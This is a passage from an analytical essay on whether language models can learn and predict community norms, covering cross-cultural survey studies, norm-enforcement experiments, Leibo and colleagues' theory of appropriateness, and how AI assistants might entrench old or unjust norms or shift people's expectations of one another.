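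Prompting the models in local languages helped somewhat. But the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. The survey is an imperfect benchmark because about 70% of its respondents were students, but telling GPT-5 to predict students' answers made little difference. Allowing for sampling error raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

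Studies of broader moral values have found similar results. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgements varied with the language of the question, but this variation did not preserve the differences between countries. The model matched people's values best in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), a press report, describes another study, in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others.

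A newcomer also has to predict what will happen if she breaks a rule. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang, Bicchieri and colleagues (2026) asked 871 Americans what observers would do, and what they should do, about 450 violations of everyday norms. The two questions correspond to Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation, applied to enforcement. People expected strangers to do nothing in 60% of answers, but expected close friends and family to do nothing in only 22%.

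The six models that Rai and colleagues tested expected far more punishment than people did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models lack the concept of conditional preferences, but the test doesn't establish this. A model that had the concept would make the same errors if its training text contained too much about outrage and too little about people minding their own business, a bias that Rai and colleagues mention as a possible cause.

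A model that predicted all these judgements correctly might still be wrong about how people would judge its own behavior, because people may apply different standards to machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used Krupka and Weber's method to measure how appropriate people consider different ways of dividing money in a dictator game. Participants considered the same division the most appropriate whether a person or a language model made it, but overall they judged the model more harshly.

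None of these tests shows that a model can find the signal in a group it knows nothing about. They cover named societies and familiar behaviour, which the model has probably read a good deal about, and an average rating doesn't show who yields to whom. The naming game involves a new convention, but the experimenter gives the agents a list of the possible names. A better test would put a model in an invented town like the one with the clock, among many irrelevant details, and measure whether its average rises from 4 to 4.5. The experimenter could then secretly replace the clock with another signal and count the clashes before the model notices.

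### Norms and institutions as a model for AI

Some researchers think that learning a community's norms should be a central aim of AI design. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, argues for this from legal theory. She and the political scientist Barry Weingast describe a legal order as a public way of classifying conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. People who share the classification know which acts others will help them punish, so it coordinates enforcement much as a traffic light coordinates drivers. The classifiers in Vinitsky and colleagues' agents draw on this idea. In 2019 Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compared an AI system's instructions to a contract, which can't cover every case. Courts and customs fill the gaps in a contract, and an AI system would need similar sources to fill the gaps in its instructions.

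In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) want to replace the usual question of how to align AI with what people want. In their view, that question assumes that people share some deep goal and that their disagreements come from misunderstanding. They think people disagree about fundamental values and live together anyway, thanks to norms, courts, legislatures and other means of settling conflicts. They therefore argue that an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each setting. For example, swearing may be acceptable from a comedy writer's assistant but not from a kindergarten teacher's. Because they think a single standard for everyone would please no one, they favor many AI systems, each adapted by the community that uses it.

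The theory of correlated equilibrium supports part of this argument, because a shared signal can coordinate people who want different things, as it does Lahno's couple. But a signal alone is not enough for people to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They also need sanctions or a concern for the norm itself. Adapting AI systems to separate communities also leaves open what happens when members of different communities meet. If one person's assistant has learned that the first to arrive goes first, and the other's has learned that the elder does, both may tell their users to go ahead.

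Leibo and colleagues are optimistic about how much AI systems already understand. In 2016, AI safety researchers thought it would be hard to specify the common sense a cleaning robot needs to throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray mobile phones. A language model can already identify a stray phone as probably someone's property. This optimism is well supported for norms that appear in countless texts, but much less so for something like the town clock. Understanding a norm is also different from following it, as in Gintis's example of the police officer and the bribe.

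### Unjust norms, old norms and the influence of AI

A system that learns norms from what people do and punish will learn unjust norms as easily as fair ones. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people once considered slavery appropriate and that women today do more than their share of thankless tasks at work because others expect them to. An AI system that had learned the customs of Tinghsien in 1889 would have advised parents to bind their daughters' feet. That might have been accurate advice about the marriage market for a single family, but giving it to every family would have helped keep the practice going.

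An AI system's knowledge of norms could also help people change them. A system could have told the landlords in Oregon that they were misjudging one another, if it had known both what they thought and what they believed others thought. Most current tests measure only one of these. A system that can tell the two apart still needs a standard for deciding when to defend a custom and when to help people abandon it, and that standard can't come from the custom itself. Leibo and colleagues rely on healthy ways of resolving conflict, but a group that is shut out of a community's institutions has little reason to accept those institutions' decisions.

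Norms also change while a model's training data stays the same. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses designers who use texts such as children's stories to train robots to behave well. Stories from even ten or twenty years ago may teach parenting norms that have gone out of fashion, and robots that follow them could help those norms persist. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports that over about twenty years, everyday norms around the world became more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A system therefore can't correct for old training data simply by assuming that everything has become more acceptable.

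Constant updating has its own risks. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did worse when their classifiers kept learning, but a frozen classifier can't follow a norm that changes. If the locals in the town with the clock reversed their reading of it, a newcomer who kept to the old reading would average a payoff of 3, less than if she had never noticed the clock and always yielded.

AI systems that many people consult may also change what those people expect of one another. If both parties to an encounter ask the same assistant, and it tells one to yield and the other to go ahead, it becomes a correlating device like the clock, but if it advises them separately and tells both to stand firm, they clash. An assistant could also change customs, though more slowly. If it told every landlord and tenant in Young and Burke's invented state that half the crop is the usual share, the southern custom would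 lose the shared expectation that supports it, even though that custom suits the poorest soil better.

Rai and colleagues worry that AI could cause a version of pluralistic ignorance. When someone asks a model how others will react to her behaviour, it may overstate how angry and confrontational they would be. If enough people believe such answers, they may comply with norms that hardly anyone wants to enforce. Local differences in norms could also fade. When Eriksson and colleagues asked four models about norms without naming a society, three gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States. People elsewhere who relied on such answers, and assumed that their neighbours did too, might come to expect one another to follow the norms described.

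This is still a conjecture, because both studies measured what models predict, not what their users come to believe. To test it, researchers would need to ask people what they expect of one another before and after they start consulting such systems, and compare them with similar people who don't.
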